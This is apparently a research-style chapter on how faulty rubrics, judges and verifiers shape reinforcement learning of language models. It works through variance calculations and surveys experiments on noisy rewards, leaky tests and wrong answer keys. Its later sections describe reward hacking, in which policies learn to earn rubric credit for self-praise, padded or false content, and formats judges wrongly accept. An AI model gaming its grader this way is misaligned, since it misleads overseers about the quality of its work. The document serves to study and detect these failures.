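A rubric gives a score instead of a pass or fail, but each criterion has a Youden's index of its own: the rate at which good answers pass it minus the rate at which bad answers do. If Jₖ is the index of criterion k and wₖ its weight, the gap in expected advantage is

Σ wₖJₖ / σ

where σ is now the standard deviation of the total score. Dividing every score by the total weight, as in the usual reward, changes the top and bottom equally and cancels out.

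In a hypothetical example, a large group of answers, half good and half bad, is graded on a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria. Five criteria are sound, and good answers pass each of them 80% of the time, while bad answers pass 40% of the time. The other five are wrong. Among good answers, and separately among bad ones, passing one criterion doesn't change the chance of passing any other.

On the sound criteria, good answers average 4 points and bad ones 2. Among answers of the same kind, a criterion with pass rate a contributes a variance of a(1 − a), so the five sound criteria contribute 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8 for good answers and 5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2 for bad ones, an average of 1.0. The difference between the two kinds adds the square of half the distance between their means, which is also 1.0. The total variance is therefore 2.0, so σ is 1.41. Dividing the 2-point difference by σ gives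 a gap of 2/1.41 = 1.41.

The table repeats this calculation for different kinds of wrong criteria, with a fully sound rubric for comparison.

| The other five criteria | Pass rate, good / bad | Mean score, good / bad | Variance (within + between) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% / 40% | 8 / 4 | 2.0 + 4.0 | 1.63 |
| Same mark for every answer | 100% / 100% | 9 / 7 | 1.0 + 1.0 | 1.41 |
| Unrelated to quality | 50% / 50% | 6.5 / 4.5 | 2.25 + 1.0 | 1.11 |
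| Inverted | 40% / 80% | 6 / 6 | 2.0 + 0 | 0 |
| Strongly inverted | 20% / 80% | 5 / 6 | 1.8 + 0.25 | −0.70 |

Half of the rubric is wrong in every row but the first. If all answers get the same mark on the wrong criteria, those criteria have no effect, and the policy learns almost as well as with ten sound criteria. If the marks on the wrong criteria are unrelated to quality, the policy learns more slowly. Inverted criteria can cancel the sound ones, and strongly inverted criteria make the policy worse. Foody's "half right and half wrong" could describe any of these cases, but training would be "unworkable" only in the last two.

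Gupta and Joshi report a training result from Y. Zhou and colleagues that fits this pattern. Negating the rubrics cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out reduced performance gradually. A missing criterion cannot separate any answers, so it resembles the row in which every answer gets the same mark. Leaving it out does more harm when the remaining criteria favour the bad answers, as in the three-item bicarbonate rubric.

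The share of wrong criteria is also a poor measure of their effect when weights differ. Suppose the five sound criteria have weight 1 and a single wrong one has weight 5, and good answers pass the wrong one 20% of the time and bad answers 80%. Only one criterion in six is wrong, but the gap is −0.44. A specialist reviewing a rubric would do better to check the heaviest criteria first than to count mistakes.

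Correlation between criteria also changes the result. If the five criteria unrelated to quality all concern layout, and an answer either passes all of them or fails all of them, they add 6.25 to the variance instead of 1.25, and the gap falls from 1.11 to 0.70. The numerator stays the same, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the criteria are correlated. Correlation can therefore weaken the push towards good answers, but it can't reverse it unless the pass rates also change.

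Nobody has measured these pass rates for a typical model-written rubric, but the RubricBench judges did little better than chance with their own rubrics. Many of those rubrics must therefore have had a gap near or below zero on the benchmark's pairs. The gap may be larger in training, where groups usually contain some responses that are easier to tell apart.

### Errors that average out and errors that accumulate

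The verifier in the coin-flip experiment made random errors, so a correct program that it failed once could pass the next time. Such errors matter less as training goes on. In the earlier example, with pass rates of 90% and 30%, a good answer has an advantage of +0.82 when it passes and −1.22 when it fails. These advantages add up to about +61, give or take 6, over 100 good answers, and about +6,120, give or take 61, over 10,000. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the random variation grows only with its square root.

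A persistent error doesn't shrink this way. Suppose the verifier still fails 10% of good answers, but always the ones that split the bicarbonate into two 75 mEq doses. Every such answer gets −1.22, and the policy stops splitting the dose. That may do little harm if the policy can give the right treatment in other ways.

Persistent false positives are more serious. Suppose that of every 100 answers from the policy, 50 are good and pass, 35 are bad and fail, and 15 are bad but pass because they contain something the verifier always accepts. J is 0.7, so if the errors were random, the policy would eventually get everything right. But each of the 15 accepted bad answers gets the same reward as a good one. If training raises the probability of both kinds in proportion, the failing answers disappear and the policy settles at 50/65, or 77% good. Training then stops improving the policy, because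 every answer gets the same reward.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this difference by training two small open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always determine the true answer. They added either random grading errors or systematic ones, meaning errors tied to some feature of the answer. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. One systematic error, failing correct answers that used a common formatting mark, had the same result because the models learned to avoid the mark.

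Accepting wrong answers that contained a particular word had lasting effects, and their size depended heavily on the word. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% when the accepted word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". After opening an answer with "Certainly", the model mostly went on to reason correctly. With "python", it wrote what looked like a program and then made up the program's output.

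The researchers repeated the test with many three-token phrases. For each phrase, they averaged the true advantage of the answers that contained it before training. Phrases that were already common led to collapse if this average was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases associated with bad answers tended to disappear. The ten-criterion table shows the same pattern, since a wrong criterion does the most harm when bad answers pass it.

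Unlike these verifiers, a rubric spreads the reward over several criteria, which limits some of the damage. In the experiment, a single word earned full marks, so a model that used it could not raise its reward by getting the sum right. In a ten-item rubric, an easy layout criterion earns one point. Once every answer passes it, it no longer affects the advantages, and the sound criteria can still separate good answers from bad. The policy has learned an unnecessary habit, but it can keep improving. This protection fails when the habit makes the answers worse or when the wrong criterion carries most of the weight.

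Most rubric errors are persistent, even those that began by chance. A model might include a bad criterion in only one draft out of ten, but if a developer stores and reuses that draft, the criterion applies every time the task comes up. Writing a new rubric for each update would make such errors random, so they could average out. It would not restore requirements that the model omits from every draft, as the models in RubricBench often seemed to do. A judge's inconsistent pass-or-fail decisions on a vague criterion, by contrast, are already random.

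### One odd rubric, or a bias in thousands

A persistent error in a single rubric has few chances to do harm. Rad and colleagues went through their training problems twice, so a faulty rubric in such a run would contribute to only two of more than a thousand updates. The error may also push the policy in a direction that no other rubric does. A criterion that requires the JSqlParser library affects how the policy converts SQL queries but has little effect on how it writes legal memos.

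Mistakes that differ from task to task partly cancel, so a small bias shared by every rubric can have a larger total effect. If 10,000 rubrics each push the policy one unit towards longer or shorter answers, with the direction decided by a coin toss, the net effect is typically about 100 units. If every rubric also has a bias of 0.05 units towards longer answers, those biases add up to 500 units, five times the net effect of the random pushes, even though each bias is only a twentieth the size of a single push.

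A specialist reading rubrics one by one might fix the JSqlParser item and miss the bias, because no single rubric looks bad. For example, the SQL rubric has no item for admitting limits, which is a small gap in one rubric. If the same model leaves that item out of thousands of rubrics, the policy never gains by admitting what it can't do, and may lose marks for it. Having several models write the rubrics may not remove such a bias. Gupta and Joshi cite Kohli's study of a related problem, in which nine frontier judge models made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

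Research on how habits spread during reinforcement learning indirectly supports this reasoning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. The framework implies that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model of reward-seeking, in which a policy reasons about what will earn reward. In the toy model, such reasoning can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are varied enough. Neither work is about rubric errors, but a habit that thousands of rubrics reward has the same advantage over one that a single rubric rewards. Adding more tasks with the same bias would increase that advantage.

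The same averaging can also protect the policy from wrong rubrics. Suppose that three fifths of a developer's rubrics give a gap of 1.41 and two fifths give a gap of −0.70. For a skill that all the tasks share equally, the average gap is still about +0.57, so the policy should improve at that skill even though many of the rubrics train it in the wrong direction. When a task depends on knowledge specific to that task, the other rubrics don't offset the errors in its own rubric.

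### What the formulas leave out

The basic formula ignores two common restraints on the update. The first is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving too far from the original and which Rad and colleagues switched off in their experiment. With the penalty on, training stops where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the original model. Random errors weaken the push, so they lower the final accuracy as well as slowing training. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this and give a formula for the balance point. For example, suppose a policy starts at 20% correct, and the verifier rejects a quarter of correct answers and accepts a quarter of incorrect ones, so that J is 0.5. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the policy settles at about 65%, whereas a perfect verifier would bring it close to 100%. With a strength of 0.1, the policy ends up close to 100% with either verifier.

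Clipping, the other restraint, limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. Rad and colleagues show that it makes little difference when the steps are small. Gupta and Joshi report that R. Shao and colleagues raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points with random rewards. Rad and colleagues' theory does not account for this gain, because J is 0 for random rewards and the formula gives only drift. Clipping may have amplified useful habits that the model already had, but the model may also have seen the benchmark's problems before. Other model families gained little or got worse.

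A more serious limitation is that J changes during training, because it is an average over the answers that the policy currently writes. In the example with 15 accepted bad answers, J falls from 0.7 to 0 without any change to the verifier, because the policy no longer writes the answers that the verifier would have caught. Rad and colleagues let J change in their equations but kept the error rates fixed in their experiment.

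Egashira and colleagues show that J measured before training can be misleading. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct sum, above or below, and accuracy levelled off too low. Making the verifier accept near misses on only one side reduced false positives and raised J at the start, but the trained models did worse, apparently because they learned to overshoot or undershoot. In another test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. J was close to 0 at first, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and its arithmetic then improved. A developer who measured J only before training would have preferred the one-sided verifier to the two-sided one and expected almost no improvement from the one that rejected English answers.

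## Experiments on how much verifier error training tolerates

In theory, a policy can learn from a verifier that makes many random errors, as long as J stays above zero. But the errors can slow learning, and because developers stop training after a limited number of steps, the resulting model can still be worse. Researchers have mostly measured this effect in programming and mathematics, where they can start with a nearly correct verifier, add a known amount of error and compare the trained models.

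### Four ways to flip a test result

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained two open models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on 374 short Python problems. The three researchers work at Handshake AI, the data supplier behind *Rubricon*. For each problem, the model being trained writes 16 programs, and each program is run on three unit tests, so the results form a grid with a row for each program and a column for each test. A program's reward is the share of tests it passes, much as in a rubric with three equally weighted criteria.

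The researchers flipped passes and fails with probability p, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. They varied which results flipped together. The table gives the best average reward each model reached on 90 other problems, scored with the real tests, when p was 10%.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| One program's result on one test | 0.854 | 0.875 |
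| All of one program's results | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every result for the problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |

Flipping the whole grid sounds like the worst case, yet it did little harm. If a program's reward is r, the flip changes it to 1 − r. The group's mean m becomes 1 − m, so the program's distance from the mean changes from r − m to −(r − m), while the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage A therefore keeps its size and changes its sign. Since this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

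(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

With 20% noise, the policy gets on average 0.6 of the correct push, in the correct direction.

Errors in individual programs' test results distort the comparison within the group. Suppose that four programs pass three, two, one and none of the tests, which gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If only the best program's results flip, it ties with the worst one at −0.90, and the second-best program rises to +1.51. The difference between flipping one program's results and flipping the whole grid is greatest once the policy has mastered a problem. If all 16 programs are correct, flipping the whole grid gives them all a score of zero, so the policy learns nothing. Flipping only one program's results makes it look worse than 15 others that are just as good.

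Most of the noisy rows in the table come from one or two training runs, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but their direction is the same in both models.

### How much noise Qwen3 8B tolerated

Plesner and colleagues then raised the rate of whole-grid flips in steps, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each rate. The untrained model scored 0.487.

| Noise rate | Share of the advantage left | Best score | Points from clean | 95% interval |
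|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 | | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

A run's best score overstates its performance because it favors lucky evaluations, so the researchers also averaged two fixed evaluations late in training. By that measure, the noisy runs scored within 1 point of the clean score of 0.890 at every rate tested up to 20%, and about 2 points below it at 30%. The clean runs had nearly levelled off by then, which may have allowed slower runs to almost catch up.

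A 1-point margin is very small for this experiment, since one problem in 90 is worth 1.1 points. At 20% noise, the interval for the late scores runs from 2.9 points below clean training to 1.8 points above it. The intervals cover only the variation between runs, and would be wider if they also accounted for the choice of problems.

The last row is odd because the model still improved at 50%, where the flipped tests carry no information about which program is better. The noise did not affect the format penalty, so an answer without a marked code block always got −0.25. Early answers often hit the length limit before they reached the code, and the policy could gain a lot of reward just by finishing in the right format. Some of the improvement at lower noise rates presumably has the same source, but the researchers could not separate it from better programming.

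At 40% noise, the share of problems solved on the first try peaked at 75.6%, against 81.4% with clean tests. Given 16 tries, both models solved 89.4%. The model trained with noise could still find the solutions but produced them less reliably.

Other researchers have cited an earlier version of this paper as evidence that training tolerates 15% noise, but the later version states that the results establish no general threshold. It also undercuts the advice to prioritize a verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right), which Gupta and Joshi attribute to the earlier version. To compare false positives with false negatives, the researchers had used two separate random decisions, one to fail every test and one to pass every test. Whenever only one of them took effect, all the programs got the same reward as one another. Swapping the two error rates therefore left the learning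 signal essentially unchanged, so the experiment could not show which kind of error is worse.

### When a model predicts the test results

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge model, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the judge's marks kept rising.

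The small judge did more damage than random flips at a rate of 40%. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct programs they marked, but more of the programs the small judge accepted were wrong. A judge's mistakes depend on what a program looks like, so training can reinforce the kind of program the judge wrongly accepts. Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. They ran each judge only once, and the two judges marked different programs because each policy developed differently.

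Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Yan and colleagues that points to the same conclusion. Judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In the coin-flip experiment, a verifier that was right 80% of the time did almost no harm. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who measured a judge's accuracy at 80% would be unwise to rely on the coin-flip result.

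### Test suites that were already leaky

The original tests for these Python problems are also faulty, because three tests can't catch every bug. A wrong program that passes them once will pass every time, so the error is persistent, like a wrong criterion in a stored rubric. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) compared training on the original tests with training on a much larger set for the same problems, with about 105 tests each. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main predictions and the analysis before collecting the data.

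Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, five times in each condition, each time for 400 steps on the same 250 problems. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, scored with the larger tests, the models trained on the leaky tests were only 0.20 points worse, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. Zhang repeated the design with two other model families, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.2, and the upper bound again stayed within the 1.5-point margin set in advance.

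Zhang then examined all 2,821 cases in which the original tests rewarded the first policy for a program that failed the larger set. Only 47.6% of these programs were verifiably wrong. In the other two families, the shares were 45% and 63%. The larger tests apparently reject some acceptable programs, so the experiment compared two imperfect verifiers. A flawless one might have produced a larger difference.

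Training did not teach the policy to exploit the leaks more often. Wrongly accepted programs made up about the same share of the results in the first steps as later, and that share did not grow when training continued to twice the length. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training. In the largest group, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. This fits the earlier argument that an error specific to one task has few chances to do harm. The finding doesn't cover errors shared by thousands of tasks, and Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

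Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The counts predicted well on which problems training would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 leakiest suites removes about half of these mistaken rewards. A developer could check rubrics the same way, but would need a more reliable grader in place of the larger test set.

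### The dispute over spurious rewards

R. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched an incorrect answer key worked nearly as well. If this held generally, it would hardly matter who wrote the grading criteria.

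Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 randomly chosen answers from the supposedly wrong ones and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had treated equal expressions as different. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and some manual inspection, they discarded 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems whose listed answers were actually wrong.

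The same model trained on these was 9.0 points less accurate on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points less accurate on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Its first-try accuracy was still slightly higher than before training, so improvement alone doesn't show that a reward was any good. A fairer test is whether the reward leads to higher accuracy than one for format alone.

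These errors resemble Foody's homework comparison more closely than coin flips do, because the wrong answers came from the same model before training. The policy could easily reproduce them, and its average reward was 149% higher than on the correct key. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer than it had before training.

They also tried intermediate error rates. With 10% of the answers wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. With half of them wrong, five modified training algorithms finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct answers, and hardly improved on GRPO trained with the same faulty key. One of the five corrects for errors mathematically and was given the true error rate, but it assumes that errors are random. Getting half the answers wrong therefore reduced accuracy considerably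 here, but hardly made training "unworkable". Results with a rubric might be better or worse, since half of these problems had a completely correct key, whereas Foody was describing a mixture of sound and faulty criteria.

Human annotation errors also harmed training. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from BIRD, a collection in which a model turns a question into a database query, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate after training on the corrected version than on the original. The errors were persistent and occurred naturally, so this is some of the best evidence that faulty references harm training at a realistic scale.

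Zhu and Kang consider the claims of robustness invalid. Their case is strong for wrong answer keys but weaker for random rewards, because their random condition used random numbers as the answer key. A policy would almost never match such a number, whereas purely random rewards would reward it regularly. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains from random rewards unsettled. Besides clipping, the main suspected cause is contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on problems from 2025. However, P. Chen and colleagues calculated that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and they also saw gains in other model families.

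### Why the studies seem to disagree

"Good enough" and "destructive" describe different errors. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi sort the training results by whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. Random errors, and false positives that the policy can trigger, mostly had the effects that Egashira and colleagues found on sums. Persistent errors that the policy can't exploit, such as Zhang's leaky tests, either do limited harm or gradually reduce accuracy. The survey puts Zhu and Kang's wrong answers in this class, which is debatable because the policy did collect more reward from them.

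Tolerance also depends on the model being trained. In work by Lv and colleagues that the survey cites, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. This difference between models is a reason to distrust any single tolerance figure, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training study of verifiers for long agentic tasks, the kind of work for which Foody's company sells rubrics.

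### From unit tests to rubrics

A wrong criterion most resembles the kind of flip, among the four, in which one test flips for all 16 programs. That kind lowered Qwen3 8B's score by less than a point. But Plesner and colleagues drew the flips anew each time, so a test that gave a wrong result once would usually be right the next time, unlike a wrong criterion in a stored rubric. They say they did not test persistent errors. Egashira and colleagues did test them on sums, and list rubrics among the settings that still need testing.

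When a judge is inconsistent, rubric scores contain errors that change each time it marks the same answer. *RAR^2* (2026) describes a method in which the judge marks each criterion several times and the developer drops the criteria with unreliable marks. The method produced better policies on three benchmarks, so even errors that should average out seem to harm training in a run of ordinary length. Where the errors fall also matters. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a test in which researchers corrupted the judge's marks and measured how far the advantages moved, without training a model. Their statistical scoring method stayed closer to the correct advantages than a plain score did when errors hit only 30% of the criteria, but did slightly worse when errors could hit any of them.

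*PAPO* (2026) compares how random scores and a systematic bias affect a policy trained to solve mathematics problems. When a rubric-based score for the reasoning ranked the correct solutions against each other, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems ended at 49.7%, compared with 43.0% when only the final answer counted. When the researchers replaced the rubric score with random numbers, accuracy ended at 37% to 39%, which was worse than using no reasoning score. The systematic bias came from scoring solutions by length and comparing those scores across right and wrong solutions alike. Accuracy then reached 43.1% before falling to 1.7%.

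### Rubrics with faults put in on purpose

In at least one experiment, researchers trained a model on rubrics they had deliberately made worse. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, took 4,500 HealthBench conversations with physician-written rubrics, altered the rubrics in five ways, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version. GPT-4.1 then scored the trained models on 500 other HealthBench conversations and on LLMEval-Med, a separate medical benchmark. The scores are averages of three runs.

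| Training rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Original | 52.0 | 56.5 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 55.6 |
| Half of the criteria removed | 43.2 | 54.8 |
| High and low weights swapped | 8.4 | 42.6 |
| Every weight negated | 4.3 | 38.2 |

(The 4.3 comes from the paper's 2026 conference version and replaces the 2.9 that Gupta and Joshi quote.)

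The researchers altered the rubrics before training, and the policy normally went through the data five times, so it trained on the same faults repeatedly. It still kept 82% of its HealthBench gain with the contradictory criteria and about 70% with the vague criteria or with half the list missing. The losses on LLMEval-Med were smaller, at under 2 points. However, reversing the weights left the policy far worse than it would have been without training.

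The milder faults are probably less harmful than the ones models make. GPT-4.1 wrote the added criteria, but all the physicians' criteria stayed, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many it added. Contradictory criteria may also partly cancel each other out. The removed half was chosen at random, so a requirement missing from one rubric would often remain in another, whereas a model that never asks for a refusal leaves that requirement out of every rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) even proposes removing a new random selection of criteria at every step to make a rubric harder to game.

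A case in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) is closer to what Foody had in mind. Qwen 3.5 9B wrote the criteria, graded the answers and was also the model in training. One task was to decide whether a video clip was humorous, and the correct answer was no. Three criteria the model wrote before training assumed the clip was humorous, and they stayed in the rubric. Two later criteria rewarded the correct answer. The software discarded a criterion only if its scores varied too little between answers, so a wrong criterion could survive even if it gave worse answers higher scores.

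Nobody seems to have measured how training changes when a known share of a rubric's criteria were written by a model and judged wrong by specialists. An experiment could replace, say, a tenth, a quarter and a half of an expert's criteria with wrong ones of this kind and keep them fixed throughout training. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on a half-wrong rubric could score anywhere from 4 to 47 on HealthBench, depending on how many of the wrong criteria favour bad answers.

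## How training exploits gaps in a rubric

A developer can check a rubric and its judge before training by having specialists grade a sample of the policy's answers. But the error rate can rise later, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake.

### How an unchecked falsehood spreads

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an omission. A model-written rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also says Paris is in Asia gets full marks.

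Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to this question. Ten are "Paris", two are "Paris, in Asia", and four are "Lyon". Each answer that names Paris scores 1 and has an advantage of +0.58, so the update reinforces "Paris, in Asia" as strongly as "Paris". If the Lyon answers disappear and the others grow in proportion, the share of answers with the false claim rises from one in eight to one in six and stays there, as with any persistent false positive.

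The omission does more harm if another criterion encourages the fault. Suppose the rubric also gives a point for background on the city, and the judge checks only that some background is present. "Paris" earns half marks and "Paris, in Asia" earns full marks. Their advantages are +0.21 and +1.88, so the update reinforces the false answer about nine times as strongly as the correct one. More answers in the next group will include background, true or false, and this repeats until they all do. Here the policy could easily learn to write "Paris, in Europe" instead, but with obscure medical facts it may be unable to distinguish true additions from false ones, and the rubric rewards both.

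### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Training also shifts the policy towards answers at the top of the rubric's scale, so errors there matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show this for training with a KL penalty of strength β. Rank the original policy's answers by rubric score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best, and let t(u) be the true rank of the answer at position u. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the fully trained policy's answers have an average true rank of

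∫ t(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. When β is 1, the top tenth of the answers carries 15% of the weight. When β is 0.1, which lets training move the policy much further, the top tenth carries 63%. A specialist who sampled the original answers at random would find only one in ten from this group.

Model-written rubrics seem to be weakest at comparing strong answers. Researchers had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone, then compared the resulting scores with GPT-4.1's own overall preferences. The two agreed on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. Ties counted as disagreements, so the rubrics may often have given two strong answers the same score rather than preferred the worse one.

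### How soon a policy finds the gap

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in the reward to see when a policy would exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score plus a 0.5 bonus for a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, a blessing, or praise of the answer itself. They tested each feature on HealthBench and a set of instruction-following tasks.

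The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. In all but one of these runs, this behavior then grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception involved a strict format that the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked.

Exploitation started sooner when the feature appeared more often in good answers early on, though six runs are too few to establish a rule. In the HealthBench run where it started soonest, answers with the feature had about the same odds of being good as those without it. In the run where it started latest, their odds were only 0.57 times as high. A check at step 60 would have found no exploitation in any of the six runs, yet the eventual harm could be large. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it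 to 47.4.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Real rubrics and judges have many faults at once, and nobody knows them in advance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, May 2026) separates two ways rising rewards can mislead. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may favour worse answers even when the judge applies it well.

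One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The model-written rubrics came from a collection called RubricHub. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

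Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge newly credited on 300 test prompts. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. The table shows the share of new credits that were wrong and, for comparison, the judge's errors before training.

| Training judge | Domain | Criteria wrongly passed before training | New credits that were wrong |
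|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 10.3% and 39% figures differ mostly because they count different things. The 10.3% is a share of all criteria, and the untrained policy met only about a quarter of them, so roughly a third of GPT-4o-mini's passes were already wrong before training. The rise from 39% to 65% happened during training, but even that may partly reflect a slowdown in real progress. If progress slowed, more of the new credits would be for borderline criteria, whose marks vary from one check to the next.

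The later decline in answer quality is clearer evidence of harm. GPT-4o-mini's marks for the medical policy kept rising, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, the policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues report a quarter, which doesn't match their scores). The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The researchers ran each setting only once, but two larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) showed the same rise in wrong credits under GPT-4o-mini.

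A test on existing answers would have given little warning. When the researchers compared the judges' marks with medical experts' on a fixed set of answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so their verdicts can also be wrong.

*Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, found the same pattern when Qwen3-8B was trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The paper attributes this partly to generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts. When a random half of the criteria was removed at each step, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 30.1%, compared with 28.2% without the removal. In a similar science test,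 it was 57.4%, compared with 50.4%.

### What the judges wrongly accepted

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge wrongly gave credit in each of 53,447 cases. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mere mention of the topic in place of the specific claim.

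GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A developer could therefore reduce the errors by rewriting criteria as well as by using a better judge. For example, splitting a criterion that has several parts would stop a judge from giving full credit to a response that meets only one of them.

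The researchers also propose a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap normally shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. GPT-4o-mini's own marks never indicated a good time to stop.

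### When the rubric favours the worse answer

A better judge cannot enforce a requirement that the rubric omits. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model's. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them. The three models also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

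| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

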